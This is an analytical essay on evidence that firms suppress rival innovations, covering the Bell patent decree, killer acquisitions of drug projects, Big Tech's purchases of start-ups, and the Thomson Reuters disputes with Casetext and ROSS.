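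Watzinger and colleagues found the increase only outside telecommunications, with no effect in the telephone equipment industry, where Bell had the most to protect. They argue that Bell could still shut competitors out of that market. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer with a free licence and a better switchboard would have had almost no buyers.

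This makes the decree weak evidence for the theory of suppression. Bell had few sales to lose in the industries where invention increased, so the replacement effect can hardly explain why its patents had held others back. Fees, the trouble of negotiating and the fear of a lawsuit are more likely reasons. In telephones, Bell had the motive Arrow's theory describes, but its patents were not the main obstacle, or at least removing them was not enough to increase invention. A patent can therefore discourage other inventors even if its owner doesn't want to suppress their work. A firm that wants to suppress an invention may also have more effective ways to do it than patents.

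The rule that kept Bell out of other industries may also have caused part of the increase. After 1956, a small electronics firm could build on a Bell invention without worrying that Bell would enter its market. Publicity about the decree may also have drawn more inventors to the patents, although those who built on them presumably found them useful.

The result doesn't show that governments should routinely force large firms to give away their patents. Bell had already done the research, so opening the patents couldn't discourage it. A company that expected the same treatment would have less reason to do research. The decree reduced this problem by letting Bell charge reasonable fees for its future patents.

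The telephone equipment industry opened further to competition after 1984, when a later settlement separated AT&T from its local telephone companies. Watzinger and Schnitzer found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022) that telecommunications patenting by American inventors then rose by 19%, and that companies unconnected to Bell accounted for the increase. Free access to Bell's patents had not produced a similar increase in 1956, when Bell still owned the telephone companies that chose which equipment to buy.

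## Do drug companies buy competing projects to end them?

Drugs are easier to follow than patents because developers have to report trials and seek approval, and commercial databases record each step even if the drug changes owners. Researchers can therefore check what buyers did with projects that competed with their own. Buyers seem to drop these projects more often than other projects they acquire. The best-known estimate is that 5.3% to 7.4% of drug acquisitions are killer acquisitions, meaning purchases made to end a competing project. Researchers inferred that figure from the difference in how often buyers drop the two kinds of project, not by confirming individual deals.

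### Following 16,000 drugs from owner to owner

Cunningham and colleagues used Pharmaprojects, a commercial database, to identify 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. They matched these with takeover records and found that 22% of the projects changed hands when the company that started them was acquired.

They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a product or project in the same therapeutic class (the disease a drug treats, such as high blood pressure) and with the same mechanism of action (how it works, such as by blocking calcium channels). The database has 230 classes, and a typical class contains seven mechanisms. The definition is strict because drugs that treat the same disease by different mechanisms may suit different patients or work best together. By this standard, 23% of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own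 work. Another 27% were in the same therapeutic class as the buyer's work but had a different mechanism.

Companies rarely announce that they have given up on a drug. The database recorded an ending for only 14% of the projects, although earlier research estimated that more than 80% end. Cunningham and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of continued development, such as a new trial or patent application, and took its absence as a sign that the project had ended.

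They then compared each project before and after its purchase, and asked whether activity fell further when the project overlapped with the buyer's portfolio. Projects that nobody bought showed how activity normally changes as drugs of the same type get older. The adjusted results were:

| Type of project | Chance of any development activity in a given year |
|---|---|
| Not acquired | 19.9% |
| Acquired, no overlap | 17.5% |
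| Acquired, overlap | 13.4% |

The last two rows differ by 4.1 percentage points, which is 23.4% of 17.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report that overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue. This figure measures the fall in yearly activity, not the share of projects that buyers ended.

Nearly all of the gap came from projects that stopped immediately after the purchase. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no activity afterwards, on a base of 71.1%. Among projects that did show some activity, overlap made no difference, so buyers were ending projects and not just slowing them down. The high base also means that most acquired projects show no further activity, whoever buys them.

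### Where the gap was largest

In theory, an incumbent has the strongest motive to end a competing project when it has few rivals and its own patent has years to run. Cunningham and colleagues split the projects at the median level of competition, which was two drugs already on sale with the same use and mechanism. Overlapping projects were 36.3% less likely to continue than other acquired projects where competition was weak, but there was no significant difference where it was strong.

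The evidence on patents is much weaker. Buyers whose own patents had more than five years left appeared more likely to drop an overlapping project, but the difference was almost zero with simpler statistical controls and very large with controls that let each type of drug develop at its own pace. The sample was also small, because the database had patent details for only some of the buyers' drugs.

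Overlap also affected which projects companies bought. The companies that bought a project were far more likely to overlap with it than companies picked at random. Size explains part of this, since a company with a hundred drugs will overlap with more start-ups than a company with five. When Cunningham and colleagues compared buyers with companies that had a similar number of projects, the effect was less than a third as large, though still clear.

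They then looked at deal sizes. American law sets the basic notification threshold at $50 million, but deals worth up to $200 million are usually exempt if the company being bought is small. Both amounts rise each year. Only overlapping deals bunched just below the higher threshold. Of projects bought for up to 5% below the threshold, 1.8% reached the market and 94.6% had ended by 2017. For those bought for up to 5% above it, the figures were 9.1% and 83.3%. There was no such difference around a made-up threshold based on $150 million.

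The bunching is good evidence that buyers with competing drugs wanted to avoid a review. It's weaker evidence that they planned to end the projects, since a buyer that meant to finish the drug might also lower the price to avoid a long investigation. The launch figures cover all deals near the threshold, not just overlapping ones, so they can't show that the overlapping deals were responsible.

### How the estimate is built

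To turn the gap into a count, Cunningham and colleagues imagine that overlapping purchases come in two kinds. Killer acquisitions have no chance of further development. All the rest do exactly as well as purchases without overlap, which show activity in 17.5% of years. If n is the share of killer acquisitions among overlapping purchases, then

13.4% = n × 0% + (1 − n) × 17.5%,

which gives n = 23.4%. Overlapping projects make up 22.7% of acquired projects, so killer acquisitions make up 23.4% of 22.7%, or 5.3%, of the total.

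The higher figure comes from assuming that the innocent purchases would have done as well as projects nobody bought, which show activity in 19.9% of years. That makes n 32.7% and the share of all acquisitions 7.4%. A third method uses only the projects that stopped at once, multiplying the extra 14.9% by 22.7% to get 3.4%.

Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate conservative. If some killer acquisitions showed a little activity before they ended, or if buyers with similar drugs were better at developing the projects they did not buy to end, more killer acquisitions would be needed to produce the same gap. Their reasoning holds if the whole gap comes from a wish to prevent competition. If buyers had harmless reasons for ending overlapping projects more often, the true number of killer acquisitions would be lower, and could in principle be zero.

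The estimate is also imprecise. The 4.1-point gap has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 8 points. That uncertainty alone would put the lower estimate anywhere from about 0.5% to 10%.

The yearly count is even less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues multiply their percentages by 856 acquisitions a year to get 46 to 63 killer acquisitions. The 856 comes from the full database, which includes thousands of projects that showed no activity after they began. More than half of all projects in that database were acquired. The main sample has about 160 acquired projects a year, and the same percentages would give 8 to 12 killer acquisitions.

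### Other reasons to stop a drug

Any harmless explanation has to account for why buyers dropped overlapping projects in particular. Cunningham and colleagues tested several.

The gap was larger, at 12.1 points, when the acquired company had only one drug. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because buyers keep the best of a company's several drugs and drop the rest.

Companies probably don't buy drug projects for the technology alone, which in medicine is usually tied to a particular molecule. If they did, their later drugs should resemble the ones they bought. Cunningham and colleagues compared the chemical structures of about 155,000 pairs of drugs, each made up of an acquired drug and one that the buyer started within five years of the deal. Drugs begun after the purchase were no more similar to the acquired drug than those begun before it, and buyers didn't cite the acquired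 company's patents more often either.

Buyers also didn't seem to want the scientists. Only 22% of the inventors at acquired companies went to work for the buyer, and they averaged 4.6 patents in the five years before the deal but 3.2 in the five years after. Patenting fell much less among inventors who went elsewhere. The records didn't link inventors to particular unfinished drugs, so a few buyers may still have moved a useful team to better work.

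Companies might also buy failing rivals cheaply for their remaining assets. Cunningham and colleagues found that overlapping companies didn't sell for significantly less than others, although they had prices for only some deals. They also found no significant drop in activity before the purchase, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. In the year before a deal, activity at overlapping projects was an estimated 4 points lower than at other acquired projects, compared with 5.4 points lower afterwards in the same test.

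These tests do less to rule out two harmless explanations. One is that the buyer wanted to avoid paying for two similar drugs. The single-drug test doesn't address this, because the choice is between the acquired drug and the buyer's own. In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) point out that Cunningham and colleagues didn't track what happened to the buyer's own drug. A buyer that dropped the acquired project and finished a better one of its own would therefore look the same as a buyer that suppressed a rival. The overlap could also be with one of the buyer's unfinished projects, so some of these buyers had no sales to protect yet.

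The other explanation is that a company with a similar drug may recognise failure sooner. It already knows the biology, has seen the side effects and can judge whether doctors would want another drug of the same kind. A start-up with a single drug has a strong reason to keep going, since its staff will lose their jobs if it stops. Suppose ten start-ups each have a drug, and nine of the drugs will eventually fail. If the start-ups keep all ten going for three years, while an experienced buyer drops the nine bad ones after one year, the buyer's projects will show much less activity, even though patients will get the same one drug either way.

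The gap appeared only where the buyer had few rivals, which neither explanation predicts. This is the best argument against both, but it is weakened by the main test, where the difference between markets with few rivals and those with more is significant only at the 10% level. The difference is clearer for projects that stopped immediately. Suppression probably explains part of the gap, but we can't tell from the data how much.

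### The European Commission's search for real cases

A competition authority can't tell from a statistical gap which deals to investigate. The European Commission therefore hired the consultancy Lear to look for individual cases among deals from 2014 to 2018. Buccirossi and colleagues included licences and research agreements as well as takeovers, because a company can also gain control of a rival's drug by licensing it.

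They used a stricter definition of a killer acquisition, which required that the deal both end a drug and be likely to harm competition. They looked for pairs of drugs in clinical trials or on the market that treated the same condition in the same way. They considered a drug discontinued if its developer reported ending the trials, or if nothing happened for at least two years and work never resumed. Then they set aside cases with an apparent technical reason, such as poor safety results or too few patients, and checked many of the others by hand.

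| Stage | All deals | Mergers and acquisitions only |
|---|---|---|
| Deals found | 6,315 | 490 |
| Enough information to analyse | 3,193 | 485 |
| At least one close overlap | 240 | 35 |
| An overlapping drug discontinued | 183 | 28 |
| No apparent technical reason | 92 | 19 |
| Still unexplained after hand checks | 89 | 17 |

The report's summary says that 37% of deals deserve further scrutiny. This refers to 89 of the 240 deals with a close overlap, which are 2.8% of the 3,193 deals with enough information. Readers have often taken it to mean 37% of all drug deals. *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025), a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, says that 37% of "all transactions in the pharmaceutical space could involve killer acquisitions". Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, gives the share of overlapping deals as "nearly 50%", apparently because it divided 89 by the 183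 deals with a discontinued drug.

Buccirossi and colleagues could not confirm that any of the 89 deals was a killer acquisition. They hand-checked only 55% of the 92 deals that reached that stage, including all 19 mergers, and ruled out three. About 41 of the remaining 89 are on the list only because nobody checked them by hand. Most of these are research agreements, where the public usually can't find out which company controls the drug.

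The hand checks show why such cases are hard to settle. Among the mergers, the most common problems were inconclusive safety evidence and doubt about whether the two drugs would have competed. In other cases, the buyer may have stopped work before the deal, or it was unclear whether the drug worked. A company's internal papers might resolve these doubts, but the researchers had only public information. They also tried using machine learning to pick out the most suspicious deals, but on inspection those deals looked no more suspicious than the others.

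The count of 183 deals with a discontinued drug can make discontinuation look more common than it was, because a deal counts if even one overlapping drug stopped, and some deals involved dozens of overlapping pairs. Buccirossi and colleagues found a discontinuation in 2,046 of 5,094 pairs, with no apparent technical reason in 500. They also didn't measure how often similar drugs are discontinued without a deal, so they can't say how many of these would have stopped anyway.

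The study could also have missed cases. Nearly half of the deals lacked enough information to analyse. The researchers left out drugs that hadn't yet reached human trials, drugs that treated the same disease in different ways, and projects that a buyer delayed but didn't end. The true number of killer acquisitions could be higher or lower than 89.

Buccirossi and colleagues found their results surprisingly close to those of Cunningham and colleagues. Before the final checks, 19 of the 490 mergers, or just under 4%, had an unexplained discontinuation, compared with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 3.4%, which was based on projects that stopped at once. The suspicious mergers also tended to involve drugs at a fairly advanced stage and markets with few competitors, as the theory predicts. But the first percentage is based on discontinuations that nobody could explain, while the second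 is an estimate of how many more there were than usual. The similarity of the two figures gives some support to the rough scale of the problem, but it doesn't show that the motive was the same.

The two studies' findings on deal sizes don't conflict. Buccirossi and colleagues found that all the suspicious mergers were worth more than $50 million, and they contrast this with bunching below a $50 million threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues found the bunching below the $200 million threshold. Public sources also tend to miss small deals.

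In a second part of the study, Buccirossi and colleagues reviewed five drug mergers that the Commission had examined at the time, and concluded that the Commission had judged the risk of a killer acquisition correctly. One was Johnson & Johnson's 2017 purchase of the Swiss company Actelion, which Paul Weiss describes. Actelion had moved an experimental insomnia drug into a new company, Idorsia, in which Johnson & Johnson was to get a minority stake. But Johnson & Johnson was already developing a similar drug with a smaller partner, Minerva. The Commission feared that Johnson & Johnson would hold back one of the two drugs, and approved the deal only after the company agreed to limit its stake in Idorsia and its influence over it.

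Johnson & Johnson later stopped developing its own drug for ordinary insomnia and turned it toward depression with insomnia symptoms, which looked more profitable. The two projects therefore stopped competing despite the safeguards. Buccirossi and colleagues attributed this to commercial and technical reasons rather than the merger. They may well be right, but an outsider could hardly have determined the cause from the drug's record alone.

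### Do acquired drugs reach the market?

In *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025) followed 33,099 drug projects begun between 1995 and 2024. They counted launches in the United States because patients benefit only from drugs they can take. Of the acquired projects, 7.7% reached the market, compared with 3.9% of the others. The difference shrank to about two percentage points after they adjusted for the type of drug, its starting year and the size of the company that began it. Acquired projects were also more likely to become drugs that had received a faster review from the American regulator, which reserves such reviews for drugs that may address an unmet need or improve on existing treatment.

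All six authors work for Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy. The article says the views are their own and not necessarily the firm's, and its main text names no outside funder.

The comparison favours acquired projects regardless of what their new owners do. A project that fails in its first year can't be bought in its fourth, so the acquired group excludes many early failures. Buyers also look for promising drugs, as Al-Chanati and colleagues acknowledge.

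To reduce this problem, they compared small companies' projects according to who bought them, counting a company as large if it had already launched a drug. Of the projects bought by large companies, 9.2% reached the market, compared with 3.3% of those bought by other small companies. They argue that large companies supply money, factories and experience with regulators. The difference persisted among projects bought within three years of their start, when it's harder to tell which will succeed. This is decent evidence that a large owner helps, although large companies may still be better at choosing projects, or more able to afford the best ones.

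They report that projects bought by large companies were nearly 24 times as likely as those bought by small companies to become the first drug with a new mechanism of action. This result is less impressive than it looks because the rate for small buyers, 0.236%, was one project out of 424. If small buyers had launched one more such drug, the ratio would have fallen by about half.

These findings don't contradict those on killer acquisitions, because Al-Chanati and colleagues didn't separate overlapping purchases from others. Suppose 5 of every 100 acquired projects were killer acquisitions and never reached the market. The other 95 would need a launch rate of only 8.1% to produce the average of 7.7%. A small group of suppressed drugs would therefore hardly lower the average, even if each case did real harm.

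Both studies use Pharmaprojects, but Cunningham and colleagues recorded an acquisition for 22% of their projects and Al-Chanati and colleagues for only 3.5%. The later study covers more recent projects and counts only acquisitions made during development, which explains part of the difference. But Al-Chanati and colleagues could match only 767 of the 4,138 deals in their records to companies with drugs in the database, so some acquisitions may be missing.

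Other research is less favourable to drug mergers. According to Buccirossi and colleagues, studies have consistently found that merged drug companies cut their research spending and file fewer patents. They also describe an earlier study for the Commission, by Informa Pharma Consulting and Szücs, which found that a project was more likely to stop if the buyer had another for the same condition. That study found no support for the industry's frequent claim that drugs move through development faster after a purchase. By contrast, Al-Chanati and colleagues cite work by Wabiszewski which found that a large company was more likely to win approval for a drug than an independent biotechnology start-up with a similar project.

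### From lost projects to lost medicines

Multiplying the number of killer acquisitions by the chance that each project would have reached the market gives a rough estimate of how many medicines patients might have lost. If buyers ended 46 to 63 projects a year, and 3.9% of those would otherwise have launched, American patients lost about two drugs a year. With the smaller count of 8 to 12 projects, they lost one every two or three years. The chance of a launch could be higher, because the projects that incumbents most want to stop may be unusually promising. Doubling it to match the rate for acquired projects would double both estimates.

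Cunningham and colleagues estimate that if the overlapping projects that firms bought had developed at the same rate as those nobody bought, about 13 more projects would have shown activity each year. They compare this with the roughly 25 extra clinical trials a year that other researchers credit to the Orphan Drug Act, an American law that subsidises drugs for rare diseases. Both figures measure research, most of which would have ended in failure.

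Losing a drug also matters less if a similar one is already on sale. By definition, these projects worked in the same way as something the buyer already had, so many would have given patients a second version of an existing treatment. But a second version can help people who respond badly to the first, and it can lower the price. Synacthen mattered mainly because it might have been a much cheaper version of Acthar.

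Cunningham and colleagues conclude that killer acquisitions harm patients through fewer drugs and higher prices, unless the deals encourage companies to start more projects. They didn't measure deaths, prices or the quality of treatment, and neither did Buccirossi and colleagues or Al-Chanati and colleagues. The harm to patients is therefore an inference from what happened to the projects.

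## Do technology companies buy rivals to close them?

The largest technology companies stop offering most of the products they buy under their original names. Critics and defenders of these deals agree on this but disagree about what it means. An app is harder to track after a sale than a drug because the buyer can rename it, move its code into another program or reassign its engineers, and no public register records which of these happened.

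### How many products disappear

Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, identified 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought from 2015 to 2017. Half were about four years old or younger. Gautier and Lamesch counted a product as discontinued if the buyer had announced its end, taken down its website, or stopped offering or updating it. By September 2019, the buyers had discontinued 60% of the products, most of them within a year of the purchase, and 27% were still running. The fate of the other 13% was unclear. Apple had discontinued 79% of what it bought and Microsoft 50%.

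Gautier and Maitry (2024), in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation*, extended the list to 329 deals through 2021 and checked it again in January 2024, using finer categories. In 28% of cases the product kept its own brand and website, and in 6% the buyer had moved it to its own site, sometimes under a new name. In 12% the product's closure had been announced, and in 45.5%, the largest group, the product had disappeared without an announcement. In total, 58% of the products were gone, close to the earlier figure.

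Gautier and Maitry also describe two studies that used different samples. Affeldt and Kesler studied apps in Google's app store and found that the five companies discontinued half of those they acquired. The surviving apps were more often free than before, but collected more data about their users. Eisfeld studied software start-ups and found that, across all buyers, 57% of acquired products were no longer available under their original names. The rate was higher when the buyer was another software company, and reached 80% when it was one of the five companies.

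The 57% is the most useful of these numbers because it gives a rough idea of what normally happens when someone buys a software start-up. Most of the products disappear anyway, so only the difference between 57% and 80% needs a special explanation. Suppression could explain it, but so could the fact that a large software company is better placed than, say, a bank to build a start-up's code into something it already sells.

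### Why a name disappears

In 2015 Amazon bought Shoefitr, which helped online shoppers choose the right shoe size and so return fewer shoes. Amazon later stopped using the service. It had no obvious reason to suppress a tool that would have saved it money, so this was probably an experiment that didn't work. In 2020 Apple bought Voysis, a voice-assistant start-up, to improve its own assistant, Siri. The Voysis name would probably disappear even if Apple used all of the start-up's code.

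A buyer may also want only the engineers and have no use for their old product. Gautier and Maitry put these deals in the group whose products disappeared without an announcement. That group therefore includes failed products, absorbed products, hired teams and possibly suppressed rivals, in unknown proportions.

One way to separate them is to check, as Cunningham and colleagues did for drugs, whether buyers close overlapping products more often than other products. Gautier and Lamesch found that a product was about 20 percentage points more likely to disappear if it served the buyer's core group of customers. But they point out that this fits two explanations equally well. A company with a strong product has the most to fear from a similar one, and it can also most easily absorb the new one's best features.

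When Gautier and Maitry sorted products by what they do instead of by who uses them, products in the buyer's main area were no longer significantly more likely to disappear. However, these products were significantly more likely to have their closure announced, and no other factor tested had a clear effect on announcements.

This finding comes closest to the drug result, but it is fragile. It depends on 40 announced closures, and companies mostly announce a closure when a product has customers who need to know. The sample may therefore favor products that had gained some users, whatever the reason for closing them. Gautier and Maitry warn that a product can also be closed because it failed technically or commercially, and that they can't infer the buyer's purpose from a closure.

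The measure of overlap is also crude. Meta, Facebook's parent company, earns its money from advertising, so its "main area" in this study is advertising. A new messaging app would count as outside that area, although it could draw away the users whose attention Meta sells. The fact that Google and Facebook bought almost no advertising companies is therefore only weak evidence that they weren't buying rivals to close them.

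### Acquired AI products

Acquired artificial intelligence (AI) products disappear even more often. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, examined 347 purchases by the same five companies between January 2015 and July 2025. They tracked what happened to the products only for the 56 AI deals made by the end of 2021, to allow time for outcomes to become clear, and compared these deals with an earlier sample from all industries.

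| Outcome for deals from 2015 to 2021 | AI companies (56) | All industries (327) |
|---|---|---|
| Still sold under its own brand | 13% | 19% |
| Moved to the buyer's website | 5% | 12% |
| Vanished without an announcement | 73% | 48% |
| Closure announced | 9% | 13% |
| Unknown | 0% | 9% |

Adding the two kinds of disappearance gives 82% for AI and 61% for all industries. The true difference is probably smaller, because every unknown case is counted in the 61% figure as a product that did not disappear. Without the unknown cases, that figure rises to 67%.

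All of the difference comes from products that disappeared without an announcement. Buyers announced the closure of AI products slightly less often than that of other products. Bottan and Gautier think the most likely explanation is that buyers wanted the technology more than the product, though they add that AI start-ups may fail more often. A company that bought a speech-recognition start-up to improve its phones would produce this pattern, but so would one that bought a promising rival before it had any customers. The table therefore can't rule out suppression.

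These deals also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are poor evidence about what large companies do with start-ups that could compete with today's chatbots.

Such purchases have become rare. The five companies made 153 acquisitions in 2015–2017 but only 47 from 2022 to mid-2025. Their purchases of start-ups, defined as companies at most three years old with no more than 50 employees, fell from 62 to 5. AI deals fell more slowly than other deals, so their share of the total rose from 18% to 29%. Bottan and Gautier suggest that the companies may have become wary of competition authorities. Their list would also miss purchases made through subsidiaries and licence-and-hire deals, in which a company takes on a start-up's staff and technology without buying the firm.

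### What happened to the patents

If large companies bought start-ups to suppress their technology, other inventors should build on that technology less after the purchase. In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) found little sign of such a drop across 1,190 start-up purchases by the same five companies plus Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. The finding is notable because Ederer also co-wrote the drug study that made killer acquisitions famous.

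Patent offices sort inventions into technology classes, and 303 of the 1,289 classes for physics and electricity contained patents from an acquired start-up. Ederer and colleagues began by comparing patenting in most of these 303 classes with patenting in matched classes of similar size and growth where none of the eight companies had made a purchase. In the classes with acquisitions, patenting was already growing quickly before the first purchase. Afterwards it rose relative to the matched classes only where more purchases followed. There was no significant change in classes with just one purchase, and no increase after the last purchase in a class.

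The buyers therefore seem to have followed innovation rather than caused it. Ederer and colleagues think this undermines the strongest version of the killer-acquisition story, in which the incumbent shuts a rival down before the field takes off. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because a company that wanted to buy up threats would also buy where start-ups were inventing the most.

A whole technology class is also too large for the loss of one project to be noticeable. The classes in the matched comparison averaged about 256 patent applications a year, while the start-ups with patents that Facebook bought had fewer than four patents each. Facebook could have shelved all of them without a visible drop in the totals. The eight companies' combined share of patents also rose as they bought more start-ups in a class, so the number of independent inventors may have fallen even if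 the flow of patents held steady.

Ederer and colleagues then counted how often later patents cited each start-up's patents. After a purchase, the start-up's patents received about 1.1 more citations a year, a large increase given that the average patent in these classes receives 0.8. Without the buyer's own citations, the increase was still 0.85. Other companies evidently kept building on the acquired inventions, or at least noticing them. Applicants and patent examiners can both add citations while an application is under review, and they may find a patent more quickly once a famous company owns it.

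Staff departures may be another reason that outsiders cite these patents. Ederer and colleagues used career histories, mostly from LinkedIn, to follow employees at 606 of the start-ups. Nearly 40% left within a year of the purchase, and more than half within three years. At Google and Facebook, they were about 40 percentage points more likely to have left after three years than colleagues who had started their jobs in the same year. At Cisco, the difference was only 5 points.

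Citations to a start-up's patents rose less when more of its staff stayed. A start-up that kept 85% of its staff gained about 0.3 fewer citations per patent each year than one that kept the average 45%. Ederer and colleagues suggest that people who leave take their knowledge to other companies. If so, a buyer that closes a start-up's product and drives away its engineers may help spread the start-up's ideas.

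### What citations can't show

About two-thirds of the start-ups had no patents, so the analysis of citations leaves them out. The share was highest for Facebook, at 83%. This omission is a serious limitation because Facebook is also the company that critics most often accuse of buying its rivals.

A product can also disappear while other companies keep citing its patents. Suppose the owner of a popular map app buys a competing app and closes it. Carmakers might cite the competitor's patents for years, but drivers would have one fewer app to choose from. Citations would show that the idea was still in circulation, but not that a competing product was gone. Cunningham and colleagues could observe that loss for drugs, but Ederer and colleagues could not observe it for software.

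They also could not easily compare threatening purchases with harmless ones. In about 91% of cases, a company buying into a technology class for the first time already had patents there. But it usually held less than 3% of the patents in the class, so its patents are weak evidence that the start-up threatened it.

In *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation*, De Barsy and Gautier (2024) study the narrower question of whether the buyer itself keeps developing what it bought. They followed 541 patents from 80 companies that the five giants acquired, from nine months before each purchase to three years after, and compared them with similar patents that the giants had cited but never bought.

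Buyers cited an acquired patent more often right after the purchase, but the increase had disappeared after a year and a half. The initial rise came mainly from technologies outside the buyer's core fields, and the later fall mainly from technologies inside them. Other companies kept building on the patents for about two and a half years, so the technology apparently still had promise. De Barsy and Gautier suspect that large technology companies buy technology outside their core fields to use it, and sometimes shelve technology that competes with their own research.

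This is the best patent evidence of selective suppression, but it could have other explanations. If the departures that Ederer and colleagues found are typical, many of the engineers who understood the technology would have left by then. A company that improves an acquired invention may also patent the improvement and cite that patent in later applications instead of the original. This would happen most often in its core fields, where it files the most patents.

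The definition of a core field is also broad. A field counts as core if the company's patents make up at least 1% of that year's total, and there are only 131 fields. By that standard, 80% of the patents Microsoft acquired were in its core fields, but many of those patents can't have threatened anything Microsoft sold.

The two patent studies mostly agree that outsiders kept using the acquired technology. Even so, a buyer could still have lost interest in an invention, because owning a software patent doesn't always let it stop others from developing the same idea.

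### The deals that authorities reviewed

In *Killer Acquisitions: Evidence from EC Merger Cases in Digital Industries*, Ivaldi, Petit and Ünekbaş (2023) examined what happened after mergers that the European Commission had reviewed. They found no evidence of killer acquisitions. They also argue that a buyer ending a product doesn't necessarily weaken competition, since the product might have failed or mattered little.

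Both points are reasonable, but the sample was small, and because the Commission mostly reviews large mergers, it consisted of the deals least likely to be killer acquisitions. A company that pays billions for a service with millions of users usually wants to keep those users, and one that wants to stop a threat early will buy something small. De Barsy and Gautier cite an estimate that more than 97% of technology acquisitions went unexamined by competition authorities. When they wrote in 2024, authorities had blocked only one purchase by the five giants. In that case, the British authority ordered Facebook to sell Giphy, a library of animated images.

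### Meta, Instagram and WhatsApp

In the most famous accusation that a technology company bought up its rivals, the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 for maintaining an illegal monopoly by buying the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014. The agency relied partly on emails in which Mark Zuckerberg described such start-ups as a threat. Facebook kept both apps, which still run under their own names and have far more users than when it bought them.

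After a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one when it bought the apps, and that the agency had not done so. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta's main competitor was Snapchat. Boasberg found that people now spend most of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching videos from strangers, much as they do on TikTok and YouTube. He therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, and Meta's share of that larger market was too small for a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

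Boasberg didn't have to decide whether Facebook bought Instagram to get rid of a competitor, so his ruling isn't evidence that the purchase was harmless. More than thirteen years passed between the purchase and the judgment, and TikTok's rise in that time helped Meta win. If an authority has to prove a present monopoly, a company may escape liability for a purchase that protected it for a decade, as long as a new competitor eventually appears.

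Even if the FTC is right about the motive, Facebook did not suppress the invention itself. Users may have lost the benefits of competition between Instagram and Facebook, such as better privacy or fewer advertisements, but nobody can observe what an independent Instagram would have become.

### Casetext and the cheaper alternative

A more recent dispute involves a product that did close. Casetext was an American legal research company that launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, in March 2023. Later that year, Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, one of the main databases American lawyers use to find court decisions. The company kept CoCounsel, which it now sells as its own, and closed Casetext's research service.

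On October 1, 2026, a small California law firm, the Rubin Law Office, filed a proposed class action over Thomson Reuters' purchase of Casetext. According to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters: ROSS Win, Casetext Antitrust Suit Explained* (2026), the complaint alleges that Thomson Reuters bought its cheapest serious competitor and shut it down, which the law firm calls a killer acquisition. The firm also alleges that Westlaw had no generative AI of its own at the time. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* likewise describes the alleged aim as removing a rising competitor to Westlaw. The law firm still has to prove these allegations.

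The main problem with the law firm's label is that CoCounsel survived. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, an incumbent has little reason to discontinue a finished product, and CoCounsel was already on sale. If Westlaw really had nothing like it, CoCounsel would also have taken few sales from Westlaw. Thomson Reuters therefore had good reason to keep it.

The research service was different because it did the same job as Westlaw for less money. An owner without Westlaw would have had much less reason to close it. So the complaint may describe a real loss to customers even though the newest invention survived. Lawyers would have lost a cheaper alternative to Westlaw, and the main effect would be higher bills.

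The case also shows how counting brands can mislead. Casetext would count as discontinued, although its most original technology is now available to Westlaw's much larger group of customers. A study that followed only CoCounsel would record a success and miss the research service.

### ROSS and the cost of a lawsuit

Thomson Reuters sued another AI challenger, the start-up ROSS Intelligence, in May 2020. ROSS had built a search engine that found court decisions in response to lawyers' questions. Thomson Reuters accused it of training the search engine on thousands of headnotes copied from Westlaw, which are short summaries of the points of law in a decision. ROSS closed its platform in January 2021. It said the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money, as Ambrogi (2026) recounts in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*.

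ROSS argued that its copying was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A federal judge in Delaware rejected this argument in 2025, reasoning that ROSS had used the headnotes to build a rival product with less effort. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. It was the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). That article is a reprint from Reuters, the news agency that Thomson Reuters owns. ROSS has indicated that it will ask for a new hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026).

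The ruling gives Thomson Reuters a good answer to any charge of suppression. Court decisions are free for anyone to use, and ROSS had bought a database of them from another company, Casemaker, for $900,000. ROSS could have written its own summaries or trained its system without any. Thomson Reuters pays to have headnotes written, and would have less reason to if competitors could copy them. Its copyright also didn't keep out every AI competitor, since Casetext launched CoCounsel two years after ROSS closed.

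One part of the court's reasoning could still help incumbents keep rivals out. According to LawFuel, the court accepted that a market for licensing headnotes as AI training data is developing and that copying could harm it, even though Thomson Reuters doesn't license its headnotes to anyone. A company can therefore refuse to sell its data to a competitor and still object that the competitor's copying harms the market for that data. Lemley and Wansley describe controlling access to data as one way large companies contain start-ups, and copyright makes that control easier to enforce. But the ruling binds only courts in one part of the country, and the judges noted that ROSS's tool, unlike a chatbot, did not generate new text.

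ROSS left the market about four years before any judge rejected its defence, so it would have been gone even if the defence had been right. Start-ups often can't afford the years of litigation that a large company can. This doesn't suggest that Thomson Reuters sued in bad faith, since it won. But a lawsuit can remove a competitor as effectively as a purchase, and it would not appear in studies of acquisitions.

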